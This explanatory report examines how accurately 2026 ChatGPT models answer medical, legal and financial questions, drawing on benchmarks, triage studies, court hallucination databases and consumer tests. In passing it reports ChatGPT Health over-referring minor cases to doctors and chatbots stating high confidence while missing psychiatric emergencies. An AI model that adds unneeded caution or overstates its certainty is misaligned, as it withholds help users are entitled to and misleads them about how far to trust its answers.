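HealthBench Professional applies a similar method to clinicians' work, including consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI deliberately made it hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors were trying to find the models' weaknesses in about a third of the examples, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

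OpenAI adjusts both scores for length, at rates it estimated by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, it subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and it adds points at the same rates for answers under 2,000. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 2,775 characters, so its raw score of 40.7 fell by about 2.3 points to 38.4.

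### Scores from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.6

The table gives length-adjusted scores out of 100. The last two rows are for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
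| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |

These scores aren't comparable with the ones OpenAI published in March, because the company has since updated the test and recalculated the older models' results.

GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement looks larger against GPT-5.3 Instant than against earlier models, because GPT-5.3 Instant had the lowest score, or tied for it, on all four tests. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant but only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant. On HealthBench Hard, it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Instant. The 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims is also measured against GPT-5.3 Instant, but there is no sign that GPT-5.3 Instant was unusually weak on facts. In March, OpenAI reported that it hallucinated less than earlier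 models on high-stakes prompts.

The August models improved much more, especially on clinicians' tasks, where OpenAI reported a 15.6-point gain for Sol. The Decoder reported that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. If that score is adjusted for length as the models' scores are, GPT-5.5 Instant was about five points below the physicians, Luna was level with them, and Sol was about ten points above.

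In *Medmarks*, an outside comparison of 61 models on public medical benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second on the open-ended tasks, which include HealthBench (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran both at medium reasoning effort, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the Instant versions would perform.

### Why HealthBench rose by only 1.8 points

The small HealthBench gain in May is compatible with false claims halving on the high-stakes set, partly because the two evaluations used different prompts.

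On HealthBench, an answer loses points for a false claim only if one of the criteria covers it. Physicians wrote roughly ten criteria per conversation, so they can't have anticipated every mistake. An answer also misses points if it leaves out needed advice or fails to ask a needed question, and making fewer false claims won't recover those points.

If one answer in five loses 15 points for false claims, the average loss is three points, and a model with 52.5% fewer such answers would gain about 1.6 points. The August results show the same pattern. Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on OpenAI's hallucination tests, but its HealthBench score was only 3.6 points higher.

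Average scores can also hide bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a research survey, notes that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. The models still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

### Physicians' answers compared with ChatGPT's

For the June post, OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health conversations. They had unlimited time and could use the internet, but not AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of GPT-5.5 Instant and older models. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and assessed their accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how helpful each would be for a health decision.

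The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models across these criteria. It also found that the model less often ignored local healthcare conditions, missed a warning sign or a needed referral, or failed to ask for more context. In March, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.3 Instant was worse than its predecessor at handling local conditions and at asking questions before a referral, so the newer model seems to have improved on these weaknesses.

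The result continues a trend. Digital Health Insights reported that in OpenAI's original HealthBench research, physicians wrote better answers than 2024 models but had no significant advantage over 2025 models.

The text of the June post doesn't give the size of GPT-5.5 Instant's lead or the number of responses that physicians wrote. It also doesn't mention blinding (hiding from the panel who wrote each answer). Reviewers may judge an answer differently if they know whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote it. Removing the names might not be enough, since many doctors would recognize ChatGPT's style.

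Length could also affect the ratings, since a physician may well write only a few sentences where ChatGPT writes 300 words. The post doesn't mention a length correction like the one for HealthBench.

OpenAI had also prepared its models for this kind of evaluation. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, which turns their feedback into criteria for measuring its models. The doctors who wrote the competing answers may never have seen such criteria. This could give the model an advantage in the ratings, though it doesn't make its answers any less useful to patients.

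GPT-5.5 Instant scored below physicians on HealthBench Professional. Both this result and the June ratings could be right, since the June conversations were representative and HealthBench Professional has many cases chosen for their difficulty. The model may write better answers than physicians to everyday questions but worse answers to hard clinical ones.

OpenAI also wrote in June that GPT-5.5 Instant was now comparable to its Thinking models on its most challenging health tests. The HealthBench Professional scores don't obviously support this. The base version of GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*), nearly ten points more than GPT-5.5 Instant scored in May. However, OpenAI based its statement on combined results from several tests, and it may have used a later version of the Instant model.

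### The 71% fall in flagged health answers

OpenAI also runs monitors on ChatGPT traffic that flag possible factual errors in health answers, using methods it describes as privacy-preserving. According to the June post, the share of answers with at least one flagged issue had fallen by 71% in two months, a period that included the launches of both GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant.

This measure differs from the May test in almost every respect:

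| | 52.5% reduction | 71% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | Health conversations in ChatGPT |
| Detector | Automated grader with web access | Monitors that flag possible factual errors |
| Unit | False claims | Answers with at least one flagged issue |
| Comparison | Two Instant models on the same prompts | Traffic from two periods, with whichever models people used |

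OpenAI warned that the May results didn't reflect ordinary use, and the 71% figure helps address that limitation. ChatGPT receives billions of health messages a week, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the comparison is less controlled, because people asked different questions in June than in April. If more of the June questions were about hay fever and fewer about drug doses, the share of flagged answers could fall without any change in the models. Such a shift could explain some of the 71% reduction, but probably not most of it.

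OpenAI doesn't describe how the monitors work or how often they are wrong. A monitor without web access might flag an impossible dose but miss an outdated vaccination schedule. If the newer models' remaining errors are subtler than the old ones, the monitors will miss a larger share of them, and the improvement will look larger than it is.

The reduction per answer was also larger than the 52.5% reduction per claim, which is a little surprising because, if errors are independent, the share of answers with an error falls by a smaller percentage than the share of claims with one. The models may have improved more on everyday health questions than on OpenAI's difficult prompts. Changes in the questions, the mix of models or the errors the monitors missed could also explain the gap.

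The post does not give the share of answers the monitors flagged in April. If it was 1%, the June share would be 0.29%, which is still 2.9 million of every billion answers.

### What people do with a chatbot's advice

An accurate answer helps only if the user has given the chatbot the right information, understands the reply and acts on it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomized trial of nearly 1,300 people, published in February 2026. Doctors wrote the trial's scenarios, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother feels constantly out of breath.

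Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to the hospital. Some used one of three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used other methods, mostly search engines.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models given the full scenarios identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. Those who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time. People with chatbots made no better decisions about what to do than the control group.

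The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, though the models sometimes misled them too (Nature Asia, 2026). In one scenario, the patient had bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly told a volunteer who described suddenly developing "the worst headache ever" to seek immediate help. Another volunteer called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room.

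People also had trouble using the replies. The chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored correct diagnoses. Poor health literacy can make these problems worse. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2006 report in which 36% of adults had only basic or below-basic skills in understanding health information.

By a rough calculation, a more accurate model would have helped users only slightly in this trial. The models alone got 5% of the diagnoses wrong. If a newer model cut that by 52.5%, its accuracy would rise from 95% to 97.6%. If users' success rose in proportion, they would come away with the right diagnosis about 36% of the time instead of 35%.

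The trial is weaker evidence about GPT-5.5 Instant, since it tested GPT-4o, which is several generations older, and participants acted out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. OpenAI's June panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant was better than older models at asking for missing context, which could help with the problem the Oxford researchers found. If GPT-4o had asked the second volunteer whether the headache came on suddenly, it might have recognized the emergency.

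### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Other researchers have tested ChatGPT Health, a feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the results in February, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, before OpenAI released either model in the 52.5% comparison.

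The researchers wrote 60 short cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided which options were correct.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. All 64 involved one of two conditions, a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of 128 responses on textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health made no such errors.

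ChatGPT was often too cautious with minor problems. It recommended a doctor for 65% of patients who could have stayed at home, but it never sent them to the emergency department. In borderline cases, where physicians considered two options reasonable, 96% of its answers were acceptable. A friend's reassurance made it more likely to change its recommendation in these cases, from 3% of the time to 13%.

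The asthma answers show that a chatbot can give wrong advice even when its facts are right. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended waiting for an appointment. A grader that checked the factual claims one by one could easily pass this answer.

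ChatGPT Health's crisis warnings were also inconsistent. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same patient also supplied normal test results.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the researchers don't think people should give up on AI health tools, but they recommend going straight to medical care for symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath.

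### GPT-5.3 Instant on the same cases

The test's format may account for much of the 52% figure. The prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, the baseline for OpenAI's 52.5% figure.

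Six models answered questions in four formats, two with the original wording and two rewritten in a patient's style and checked by a clinician. The models answered with a letter or in their own words. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted the free-text answers into letters for scoring.

| Wording and type of answer | GPT-5.3 Instant: correct on all cases | Six models: emergencies rated too low |
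|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.7% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 83.3% | 35% |
| Patient's style, free text | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patient's style, letter | 86.7% | 21% |

The answers were more sensible than the 50% error rate suggests, though that rate looks as bad as the original result. For the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the models' advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders scored much of this same-day advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, including some of the hardest to score, considered 20 of them safe. The clinician also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

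This favors the chatbots, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. They also tested the models directly, not through ChatGPT Health, and only one clinician reviewed the answers.

Conditional advice also leaves more for the patient to do. About 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. A patient with no meter has to notice the instruction for people who can't check their glucose. When GPT-5.3 Instant answered in free text, it chose an acceptable level of care in 82.5% of cases with measurements or test results, but in 65.8% of cases with symptoms alone, which are often all that people at home can report.

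Better instructions may make the models more accurate. When the researchers told them to reason like a frontline clinician and separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose to 90%, the highest in the study. They ran this test only once.

A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help identify a missed emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated a psychiatric emergency.

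### ChatGPT-5.5 on breathing problems in July 2026

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of ChatGPT in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July they used the consumer website to ask "ChatGPT-5.5" 150 questions about asthma, pneumonia, lung screening and other respiratory topics. The website showed them only that model name, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.5 Thinking wrote the answers.

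Unlike OpenAI's June post, the paper describes its blinding. Two respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. To count as acceptable, an answer had to be accurate and safe, mention the essential warning signs and recommend sufficiently urgent care.

The physicians accepted 88% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74% for Grok 4.1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions again several days later, it gave clinically consistent advice 94% of the time.

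The physicians accepted 96% of ChatGPT's answers to low-risk questions but 78% of those to high-risk ones, in which the patient needed emergency care. ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in four of the 50 high-risk cases, or 8%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The 8% rate is much lower than ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the two studies used different questions and scoring, so the difference doesn't show how much ChatGPT improved.

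The physicians rejected 18 of ChatGPT's 150 answers but found major factual errors in only four, so at least 14 failed for other reasons, such as an important omission, a missed warning sign or advice that wasn't urgent enough. Correcting the errors in those four would have raised the share of acceptable answers from 88% to at most 91%.

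## Legal and financial answers in practice during 2026

Law and finance are the other two fields OpenAI names for its high-stakes set, and the company published no separate result for either. Researchers, courts and consumer groups have documented chatbot errors in both fields, but have rarely named GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Kinds of legal error

Lawyers support a statement of law by citing a court decision, usually giving its name, where to find it and the relevant page. A chatbot can get any of these details wrong.

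The best-known error is the invented case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada who cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist. Sometimes the reference is real but the case name is wrong, so a reader who looks it up finds an unrelated decision. Chatbots can also invent legislation and evidence. In November 2025 a tribunal in British Columbia found that a lawyer had cited a nonexistent "Fraudulent Transactions Act", according to the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony.

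In a misquotation, the chatbot attributes invented words to a real court decision, though it may describe the court's conclusion fairly.

A chatbot can also cite a real case for something the court never decided. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit, a defense lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* as requiring plaintiffs to show the exact defamatory words and where they came from, but Liu and colleagues found nothing in the case about identifying a speaker's defamatory words.

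Finally, a rule can be real but out of date or from the wrong place. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether someone who shouts "I resign" at a manager and walks out is still employed. The answer opened with the assumption that the user was in California, so a reader in London can see that it doesn't apply to them. Without that opening, the advice could be wrong for that reader even if every citation were correct.

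### From a misquotation to a $2,500 sanction

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery that shows how one of these errors can turn into another. The lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense his arguments. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking them himself.

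In January 2026 the defendants alerted the court to made-up quotations and legal principles in the brief. A day later the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This made the remaining errors harder to find, because a reader can search a decision for a quoted sentence but has to read the decision to check a paraphrase.

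The lawyer's clients won the fee dispute in February, but the court did not resolve the AI question then. Months later the judge, Lori Will, ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

In June a federal appeals court went further, fining the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspending them from practicing before it for six months, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected the filing.

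### More than 2,000 court decisions

Charlotin collects decisions like these in a public database. Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 12 October 2026. Charlotin's own page listed 1,502 at the end of May. Of the 1,492 US cases in the October count, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The share without a lawyer had barely changed since June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60%.

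The pattern in Britain is similar. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by October, and provisionally classed 64% as involving people without lawyers, a category that includes unrepresented companies and lawyers who represented themselves.

The rising count doesn't show that chatbots are making more mistakes per answer. Suppose people file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year and 5% contain an invented case, which makes 500 bad filings. If they file 40,000 the next year and only 2% contain one, there are 800 bad filings, an increase of 60%, even though the error rate has fallen by 60%.

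Use of AI in court has probably grown a great deal. Escher and colleagues report that the number of people filing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release. Opponents also have more reason to look for fake citations, because courts now make the side that filed them pay for the work of finding them. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them.

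The database also leaves out many errors. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing, generally where the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore misses fake citations that nobody notices.

The database also cannot show whether GPT-5.5 Instant is better than its predecessor. Only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may reflect its popularity more than its accuracy.

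### How often ChatGPT invents citations

Liu and colleagues measured how often models hallucinate legal citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference.

Early models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. Court documents usually cite several cases. If a document cites ten and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fake is about 12% at GPT-4o's rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's.

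The experiment didn't include GPT-5.3 Instant or later models, so it doesn't test the 52.5% reduction. But even if a newer model cut GPT-5.1's rate by that much, to about 3.1%, 27% of ten-citation documents would still contain at least one fake citation. The researchers didn't count misquotations or misrepresented cases here, so the share of documents with any citation error would be higher.

### Using AI to check citations

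The researchers also tested whether AI could catch such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and put errors into half of them. The errors were invented citations, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also added 300 language-model summaries of rulings, and most of these summaries were wrong.

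The models had to mark the false passages in 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. As agents, they could search the web, read decisions and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Recall is the share of errors a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 real errors |
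|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | about 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | about 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | about 20 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but most of its warnings were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. The share of warnings that are correct would probably be lower in ordinary filings, where fewer passages contain errors.

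The GPT-5 agent caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Weaker models missed about half of the altered quotations and misstated rulings. No model was reliable on page numbers, which are often available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Misstated rulings are more serious than wrong page numbers because they can mislead a court.

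Some failures had little to do with legal understanding. In three of the error categories, over a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it reached its 30-step limit. Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test included 132 correct citations that returned no result there. Gemini flagged 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. But the agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that the original lawyers had made.

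### ChatGPT's answers to legal questions

ChatGPT can do well on clearly worded questions. *VLAIR*, a July 2025 test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, gave ChatGPT and three specialist legal products 200 US legal research questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the specialist products scored 78% to 81%. Lawyers working without AI scored lower than any of the products, partly because their shorter answers left out details the graders expected.

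The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authorities. But ChatGPT was the only participant that did no worse on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, where the average score fell by 14 points.

Each question specified which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed a common source of error. The companies could also withdraw their products before publication, and the test predates GPT-5. The results show what ChatGPT could do with a good question in 2025, but people with a legal problem often don't know which facts to include.

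Escher and colleagues tested that situation in 2026 using 65 court cases about people who had sought help from non-lawyers with immigration, bankruptcy, injuries, foreclosure or family law. They rewrote each case as a person describing the problem to a chatbot and then asking for help in three messages. Across 23 models, 58% of the 26,910 replies contained what courts had treated as legal advice, meaning help that applies the law to one person's situation. The average for OpenAI's models was 76%.

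On average, the models still referred the user to a lawyer, a legal aid group or a similar source in 81% of replies. OpenAI's chat-latest did so in only 38.8%, the lowest share of any model. The researchers chose each company's default free model and its top paid model as of July 2026, so chat-latest was probably GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default at the time. For 22 of the 23 models, referrals became less common after the first message.

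A missing referral isn't a mistake in itself, and it may matter little to someone who can't afford a lawyer. The quality of the advice matters more. Four lawyers each reviewed ten conversations about their own field, held with various models, and found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Their main complaint was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts, not that they invented cases. Some immigration answers included steps that would make a migrant more visible to officials seeking to deport them. OpenAI's error rates would not count either problem if every statement in the answer was true.

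### Tax, pensions and investments

Tests of financial answers have found many of the same errors. In 2026, the British consumer organization Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools and marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy. Google's Gemini came first with an average of 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last with 58%. These are average marks, so they don't mean that 42% of ChatGPT's claims were false.

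ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist and sent a user with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, it cited US websites and stated that insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years.

Which? didn't name the model behind ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI replied that it got different results in its own testing with search turned on, and pointed to accuracy improvements in its latest models, including GPT-5.5. Google objected that 15 questions were too few. A single answer that drops from full marks to zero lowers the 15-question average by almost seven points.

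An earlier Which? test used 40 questions on money, consumer rights and other topics in September 2025, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. TechRound reported that ChatGPT scored 64% overall, fifth of six tools. Which? put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the limit on payments into these tax-free accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. A count of the chatbot's own false claims might not include this failure, because the false figure came from the user.

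One outdated number can make an otherwise correct answer wrong. In the 2026 test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had ended in October 2024. Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer in the UK made a £53,000 gain on shares in December 2025 and asks a chatbot how much to set aside. The chatbot correctly explains that the first £3,000 is exempt and that the tax is due by 31 January 2027, but it uses the old rate of 20% instead of 24%, so it gives a bill of £10,000 instead of £12,000.

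The user will learn that they owe £12,000 from the official calculation when they file their return. By then they may have spent the £2,000 difference. If they still can't pay it 30 days after the deadline, the tax authority can add a 5% penalty (£100) as well as interest. If they sold because of the lower estimate, the sale is already done. The answer might contain a dozen claims, with only the rate and the total wrong.

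Tax also seems to be harder for models than other areas of personal finance. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives results by topic for six closed models, which only their developers can run, and six open ones that anyone can download:

| Topic | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax planning | 40% to 100% correct | 10% to 30% correct |
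| Retirement planning and pension income | 65% to 100% correct | 30% to 55% correct |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse on tax than on retirement planning, and the twelfth got everything right on both. The scores differ in steps of five points, so each topic probably had about 20 questions, and small differences between models mean little.

A model can also give a correct number that answers the wrong question. If an investor asks how a fund did "last year" and means the tax year, the model might correctly calculate the return for the calendar year. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) examines this problem using records from ten Indian investment funds and eleven current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In another part of the study, AI agents answered two questions about cashing in an investment, each of which depended on one fact about the investor. The researchers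 chose the main models for that part because they had failed, so it helps explain such mistakes but doesn't show how common they are.

*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on US company filings, separates invented numbers from errors such as using the wrong period, company or financial measure. An answer that gives last year's profit as this year's is much like one that cites a real case for the wrong point, because the number does appear in a real filing.

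### Who can check an answer, and who pays

Laypeople can generally check financial facts more easily than legal ones. A tax rate or allowance has one correct value for a given year, which the tax authority publishes for free. A legal claim may depend on how a judge applied a rule, and assessing that takes training.

| Possible error | Where to check | Difficulty for a layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | CourtListener in the US, CanLII in Canada | Low, though a missing case may be real |
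| Invented quotation | The text of the decision | Low if the text is free |
| Real case cited for the wrong point | The full decision and later cases | High |
| Outdated or foreign rule | Official legislation sites and the local court's guidance | Medium |
| Wrong tax rate, allowance or deadline | The tax authority, such as the IRS or HMRC | Low |
| Wrong company figure | The filing in the US regulator's EDGAR database | Medium, since the period and measure must match |
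| Advice that doesn't suit the person | No official source | High |

Even the first check, looking up the citation, can mislead. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from genuine appeal briefs and couldn't find about 10% of them on CourtListener. Looking up citations is easier in Canada, because CanLII is free and has nearly every judgment since 2001.

In court, a chatbot's mistake often affects people other than the person who used it. Opponents spend time looking for cases that don't exist, and judges have to deal with the result. A New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

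Courts are sometimes more lenient with people who don't have lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that judges in New York's state courts weren't imposing large fines on them. But Charlotin records that in 2025 an English court ordered a father who represented himself to pay £5,900 in costs, partly because he had relied on fake cases.

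A client can sue a lawyer for malpractice, but Escher and colleagues note that this remedy generally doesn't apply to advice from someone who isn't a lawyer. *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, a case before a US court, raises the question of whether a chatbot can practice law at all. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license when it advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool".

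Users who act on a wrong financial answer usually bear the loss alone. For example, a taxpayer still owes the correct amount whatever a chatbot told them. Which? reports that a review for Britain's financial regulator discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, but consumers can't yet do so.

### OpenAI's policy on professional advice

OpenAI doesn't forbid people from asking ChatGPT about their own legal, medical or financial problems. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit customers from making or selling AI tools that give other people personalized advice that requires a professional license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not present the AI as holding professional credentials.

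The earlier wording, from October 2025, was broader. It barred people from using OpenAI's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional took part, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A reader could have taken this to cover someone asking about their own divorce. The new version clearly applies to companies and others who provide AI tools, such as a startup that sells a chatbot for immigration advice.

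Another rule in the policy requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions, including submissions and transactions, in areas such as law, medicine, finance and insurance. A person may therefore ask ChatGPT to draft a court document or explain a tax form, but having an AI agent file either one without human review would break the rule.

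## The models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant from August 2026

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model for three months, and OpenAI changed the model at least twice in that time. By December, paying users had moved through three more models and free users through two.

### The May and June updates

OpenAI's system card for the August models lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in its safety tables. The scores below show how often each version avoided disallowed content on prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty:

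| Test | Original | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |

These tests show that the versions could behave quite differently, but none of them measures factual accuracy, and the card's text has no factuality result for either update. ChatGPT's default model in July may therefore have made more or fewer false claims than the one OpenAI tested for the 52.5% figure.

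It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.5 Instant was the baseline for the August hallucination results. According to the card, values for older models come from their latest versions, which would mean the June update. But GPT-5.5 Instant's scores in the card's health table match those from May to the decimal, and its average answer lengths match too, so at least those values seem to come from the original model.

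When users reached their GPT-5.5 Instant limit, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller fallback model that didn't appear in the model menu. This was GPT-5.3 Instant Mini until 6 July, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say the new model had "fewer factual issues" in testing but give no number. Someone asking several questions about a tax return in June could have received the first answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and the rest from GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, which the 52.5% figure doesn't cover.

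### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August

On 6 August OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with two models. Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, became the default that week for people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

For Plus and Pro users, "Instant" became a setting on Sol, which gave both quick and slower answers, with a slider to control how long it reasoned. Free users got a Think button for harder questions. In September OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to deeper reasoning, except for safety purposes. A subscriber who asks a difficult tax question at the Instant setting now gets a quick answer unless they choose a slower one.

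OpenAI tested both models on the same three kinds of prompt as in May, and this time it gave a reduction for each:

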